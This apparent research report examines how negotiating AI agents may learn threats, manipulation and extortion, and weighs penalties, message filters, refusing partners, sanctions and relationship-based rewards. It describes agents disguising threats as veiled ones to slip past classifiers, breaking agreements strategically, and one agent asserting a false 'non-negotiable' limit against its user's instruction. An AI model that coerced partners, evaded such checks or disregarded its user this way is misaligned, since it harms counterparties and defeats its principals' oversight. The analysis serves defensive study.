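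Users may also be better off if nobody's agent threatens, since equal threats cancel out in Nash's model and only make a breakdown worse for both sides. But each user would do better still if only their own agent threatened, so a company that sells agents to competing clients may struggle to persuade them to give up that advantage.

One possible compromise is to give the other party's payoff partial weight in the agent's reward. With a weight of 0.5, the agent still gains from every dollar it takes off the price, so it has a reason to bargain hard for its user. A threat it meant to carry out would benefit it only if the other party gave in more than 93 per cent of the time. But the agent would still gain from an empty threat whenever the other party believed it.

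## Penalties, message filters and partners who refuse

An agent rewarded only for its own side's payoff can still learn to avoid threats if they don't increase that payoff. Developers could penalize threats, block threatening messages, or train the agent with partners who don't give in. Agents could also punish each other's misconduct, or be rewarded for a whole relationship instead of a single deal. Researchers have tried versions of these measures, though mostly against misconduct other than threats.

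### Penalizing harmful acts

A penalty reduces an agent's score when the agent does something harmful, even if the harm falls on someone else. In the earlier example, a successful threat raises A's payoff from 5 to 6.5. A penalty of more than 1.5 for each threat would therefore give A a lower score for threatening than for not threatening, even if B always gave in.

In 2023, Pan and colleagues published MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text games for studying the trade-off between reward and harm. The player reads a scene and picks an action from a list. Labels record the points each action earns and any harm it does. The manipulation label covers coercing others for personal gain, as in blackmail, but also bribery, which is an offer rather than a threat. Another label covers planning harm or wishing for it. A threat could fall under either label, and neither separates threats from other behavior.

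Pan and colleagues also gave one agent an "artificial conscience". The agent learns an estimated value, Q, for each action. When a classifier rates an action as harmful enough, the training method reduces that value by a penalty λ:

Q′ = Q − λ

In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained such agents on ten of the games. In the table, points are a percentage of those available, and harm scores are scaled so that an agent picking actions at random scores 100.

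| Agent | Points | Manipulation | Intended harm | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 167 | 172 | 142 |
| Trained for points, with the penalty | 27.7 | 105 | 114 | 98 |
| Prompted language model | 12.8 | 100 | 107 | 107 |
| The same model, told to be moral | 12.4 | 99 | 90 | 108 |

Training agents to score points made manipulation much more common, which supports the general idea that agents can learn coercion when it is rewarded. But the games' writers supplied the manipulative actions and decided how many points they earned. The results also varied widely between games.

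The penalty removed most of the increase in manipulation and reduced the agent's points by only about 7 per cent. Telling the language model, LLaMA 2 7B, to be moral hardly changed how much it manipulated. That model is small and scored barely more points than random choices did, so the result is a poor guide to how current models respond to such instructions.

Penalties work best when software can check for the violation exactly, so that rewording can't disguise it. Liu and colleagues gave their buyer a score of −1 for offering more than its budget, and the rate of such offers fell from about 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

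Penalizing threats could train an agent to disguise them. Suppose the penalty is 3, and a classifier catches 95 per cent of explicit threats but only 20 per cent of veiled ones, such as "I'd hate for your other customers to hear about this." The average penalty is then 2.85 for an explicit threat, which is more than A can gain from it, but only 0.6 for a veiled one. If talks simply resume after a refusal, A benefits on average from veiled threats whenever B gives way more than 40 per cent of the time. In other settings, penalizing visible misconduct has sometimes taught models to hide it.

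A penalty above 7.5 would make veiled threats unprofitable even if they always worked. But if the classifier also flagged 5 per cent of ordinary firm offers, A would lose about 0.38 per firm offer on average. The agent might then learn to bargain more softly than its user wants.

Agents may also switch to a different kind of misconduct. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered agents away from particular harms, less killing and physical harm tended to go with more deception and spying, probably because lying was often the milder option in the games. An agent penalized for threats might similarly invent rival buyers more often.

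### Checking messages before they are sent

A message filter can stop a threat from reaching the other party. If the filter runs during training, a blocked threat can't win a concession, so the reward can't reinforce it. If developers add the filter only after training, the agent may still try to threaten, and the filter stops only the threats it recognizes.

Mujtaba and colleagues tested a related method that needs no retraining. They mixed the trained agent's preferences with those of a classifier that favours harmless actions:

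chance of an action = (1 − α) × agent's preference + α × classifier's preference

With equal weights (α = 0.5), agents steered away from manipulation had a manipulation score of 84, lower than the random agent's. But agents steered this way averaged only 15.6 points, about half of what the original agent earned. The penalty during training reduced manipulation less but preserved far more of the points.

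The researchers also steered the penalized agent toward manipulation, which raised its manipulation score from 105 to 144. Someone with enough control over a trained agent could therefore undo some of its restraint without retraining it.

Message filters could also block many harmless messages. The manipulation classifier caught 94 per cent of manipulative actions, but its published scores imply that about nine in ten of its alarms were false, because manipulative actions are rare. If a message filter had similar error rates and one message in a thousand was a threat, then out of 10,000 messages it would stop about nine of the ten threats and about 1,000 harmless messages, probably including many final offers.

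A rule against threats also requires more information than a rule about honesty. CICERO's filters could compare a message with the agent's own plan. A filter for threats also needs the facts behind the absence and willingness tests, such as how the other party would have fared without the agent. A developer who wants to stop both threats and lies needs both rules, because a threat can be sincere and a lie, such as an invented rival bid, need not be a threat.

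One practical rule would list the consequences of refusal that an agent may mention, such as ending the talks, dealing with someone else or using a legal remedy. The agent would need the user's approval to mention any others. This rule would let the lamp seller mention a real second buyer and would stop the lamp buyer from threatening false reviews. It would also let a supplier threaten to cut off a customer it had deliberately made dependent, unless the developer added an exception.

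Putting such a rule in the agent's instructions may not be enough. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), a user told the agent that a preference was a flexible target and asked it not to make up a tougher limit. The agent then told the other side that the target was "non-negotiable". This was a false commitment rather than a threat, but it broke a clear instruction.

In the same experiments, agents with a user present made more aggressive opening offers on average than agents without one, although not in every game, and conceded in smaller steps. A developer who tests an agent's compliance without a user could therefore underestimate how aggressively it will bargain.

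### Practice partners who refuse

Changing the practice partner can remove the gain from threats without changing the reward. If a refused threat ends the talks, A does better by threatening than by splitting evenly only if B gives way more than about 77 per cent of the time. If a quarter of the practice partners walk out when threatened and the rest give way, threatening earns A an average of 0.75 × 6.5, or about 4.9, slightly less than the 5 it gets from an even split.

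Partners that refuse threats must still accept reasonable offers. The buyer trained by Liu and colleagues scored 0.77 against an ordinary seller but only 0.12 against one that refused nearly everything. The researchers used that seller only in testing. An agent that trained with it might learn to accept terrible terms, because holding out would rarely earn anything.

The scripted opponents that Zhang and colleagues built for testing could be more suitable. Their formulas respond to how the other side has been conceding. If developers used such opponents in training and made the formulas ignore the agent's words, a threat would neither improve nor worsen the agent's result. An agent that already made threats might therefore keep making them, and after release they might work on people. Training would discourage threats only if the partner responded less favorably to an offer that comes with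 a threat than to the same offer without one.

The experiment by Chawla and colleagues shows that a fair partner isn't necessarily firm. Besides the imitation model and the selfish agent described earlier, they used a practice partner trained with a fairness reward. The selfish agent that practised with this partner failed to reach a deal in 24.4 per cent of its talks with people, a higher rate than the selfish agents that practised with the other two. In tests between agents, selfish agents with little experience of failed talks tended to exploit fair ones.

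Training a partner to walk away from bad deals also requires a carefully designed reward. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made agents less selective about deals. The agents received a reward of 0 both for sensibly walking away and for accepting a deal worse than none, so they had no reason to prefer walking away. The paper suggests penalizing deals that fall below an agent's reservation value.

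It also proposes training against a population of models or earlier versions of the agent, since an agent trained with a single fixed partner may learn tricks that work only on that partner. But if A can tell which partners will give way, training against a varied population would teach it to threaten only those. With the same mixture as before, A would get 6.5 from three quarters of its partners and 5 from the rest, for an average of about 6.1.

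### Punishing broken agreements

Partners can also retaliate. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) studied retaliation among Diplomacy agents that could make formal agreements about the next turn. Under one set of rules, two players could agree not to attack each other, and under another they could agree on exact moves. The agents looked for good agreements by simulating the next turn and applying the Nash bargaining solution. Agents that negotiated won up to 2.5 times as often as otherwise similar agents that could not communicate.

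Since agreements in Diplomacy aren't binding, the researchers also built agents that agreed to a plan and then chose whatever move was best for them, assuming the other side would keep its word. These agents won two to three times as often as those that always kept their agreements.

Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. Some agents stopped negotiating with anyone who had broken an agreement with them. Others, called sanctioning agents, spent the rest of the game choosing moves that maximized

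own chance of winning − agreement-breaker's chance of winning

Both defences reduced the advantage of breaking agreements, and sanctions reduced it more. When most players were sanctioning agents, the agreement-breakers won less often than the sanctioning agents.

The researchers then tuned an agreement-breaker to do as well as possible against six sanctioning agents. It waited until it had a lot to gain from breaking an agreement and the others were too weak to retaliate effectively. Under the non-aggression rules, it broke agreements at turn 82 on average, in games that averaged 101 turns. It kept at least 99.7 per cent of its agreements under either set of rules and won only 1.0 to 1.7 per cent more often than the sanctioning agents.

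Sanctions can therefore make selfish agents keep their word. But the study doesn't show that rewarding agents for their payoffs teaches them to punish, because the researchers programmed the sanctions. Punishing also hurts the punisher, and Kramár and colleagues warn that agents free to keep learning might stop doing it.

Sanctions closely resemble threats, although these agents never announced what they would do because they exchanged only proposed agreements. Had one said, "Break our agreement and I will attack you for the rest of the game," the statement would count as a threat wherever the attacks would lower its own chance of winning, since its original goal would then give it no reason to attack. The rule for sanctions has the same form as the relative score discussed earlier, which can reward an agent for carrying out a threat that hurts both sides. Merely refusing to negotiate with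 a partner who broke an agreement is closer to taking an outside option.

Whether deterrence is acceptable depends partly on what it protects. By Wertheimer's moral baseline, demanding compensation from someone who has broken a fair agreement may not be a threat. If the lamp buyer backs out after the seller has turned away another customer, the seller can reasonably warn that it will claim the lost profit. Threatening the buyer with false reviews would go far beyond seeking compensation.

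This suggests that an agent should punish only clear breaches of agreements that the other side was free to refuse, keep the punishment in proportion to the damage, and stop once the other side has made amends. The Diplomacy agents punished only clear breaches, since software could compare each move with the agreement, but they treated small and large breaches alike and never forgave. Outside a game, an agent could mistake an honest disagreement for a breach, as happened between the fair agents that Stastny and colleagues trained. If a supplier has used threats to obtain a contract, sanctions for breaking it would protect what the supplier gained.

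Agents could also punish threats, for example by refusing further business with anyone who makes one. Kramár and colleagues didn't test this. Such a penalty would be harder to apply than their rule, because a threat in free text is harder to verify than a forbidden move.

### Rewarding the whole relationship

A reward for a single deal leaves out the cost of driving a partner away. A developer could add that cost by scoring the agent on

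payoff today + value of the next deal × chance that the partner returns

A simulation can run another deal to see whether the partner returns. With people, a developer might ask how the talks went. Chawla and colleagues had people rate their satisfaction and how much they liked the agent on five-point scales. People rated agents trained for fairness higher than selfish ones. Among the selfish agents, the one that had practised with a selfish partner was rated highest, close to the fair agents. The study didn't test whether people would deal with any of these agents again.

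Even an actual return may not show willingness, because a partner such as the pump manufacturer may have nowhere else to go. To test for willingness, a developer could give the simulated partner an equally good alternative before the next deal and reward the agent only if the partner still chose the agent.

Long-term rewards can also encourage coercion when the partner is learning. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained small language models on repeated games. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting, and each earned 1.00 per round.

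The researchers then made one model far-sighted. Its partner updated after every 20 rounds, but the far-sighted model updated only after 100 and was rewarded for the whole period, including the effects of its partner's learning. It first kept its partner cooperating, then increasingly exploited that cooperation. It earned 3.96 per round, while its partner earned 0.10.

They also used Chicken, in which each driver wants to go straight while the other swerves, and a crash is terrible for both. The far-sighted model quickly learned to go straight and earned 2.98 per round, while its partner learned to swerve and earned 1.01. The models exchanged no messages, so neither made a threat, but the partner learned to give way to avoid harm, as a bargaining partner might learn to give in to threats.

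Researchers call a related strategy extortion. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can enforce the relation

own gain = χ × partner's gain

where both gains are measured from what the players earn when both defect, and χ is greater than 1. If χ is 3, a partner that gains 0.5 hands the extorter 1.5. The partner can increase its own gain only by cooperating more, which increases the extorter's gain three times as fast. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) describes what its researchers believe was the first learning algorithm to discover such a strategy for itself.

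Extortion may turn into cooperation when each side can extort the other. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why agents that take each other's learning into account sometimes cooperate. According to this explanation, a far-sighted agent does best by extorting a short-sighted learner, but two far-sighted agents push each other toward cooperation.

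Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, tested this in steps. They first trained an agent against many simple players with fixed rules, so that it learned to adapt to its partner during a game of 100 rounds. A new agent trained against this one learned to extort it. When the researchers trained two extorters against each other, both became more cooperative.

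The researchers then combined the steps, having agents play half of their games against other learners and half against randomly chosen fixed-rule players. These agents learned to cooperate. They ended up defecting if the fixed-rule players were removed, or if the researchers told them at the start whom they were facing. A varied set of partners therefore helped only when the agents had to learn about each partner by dealing with it.

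Language models can learn a similar balance. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a model with a method that favours mutually beneficial actions when past dealings have gone well. The model cooperated with copies of itself and with a partner that always cooperated, but defected against one that always defected. In a game of trust and division, it cooperated with agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards and avoided being exploited by selfish ones.

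Bargaining agents may face partners less far-sighted than they are. A large retailer's agent could be rewarded over years of sales, while each customer's agent learns from a few purchases. The retailer could then gain by teaching customers' agents that resisting leaves them worse off, especially if the customers can't easily buy elsewhere. To find out whether it would do so with threats, researchers would have to let such agents write free text and compare the threats they make to partners that learn and to partners that stay fixed.
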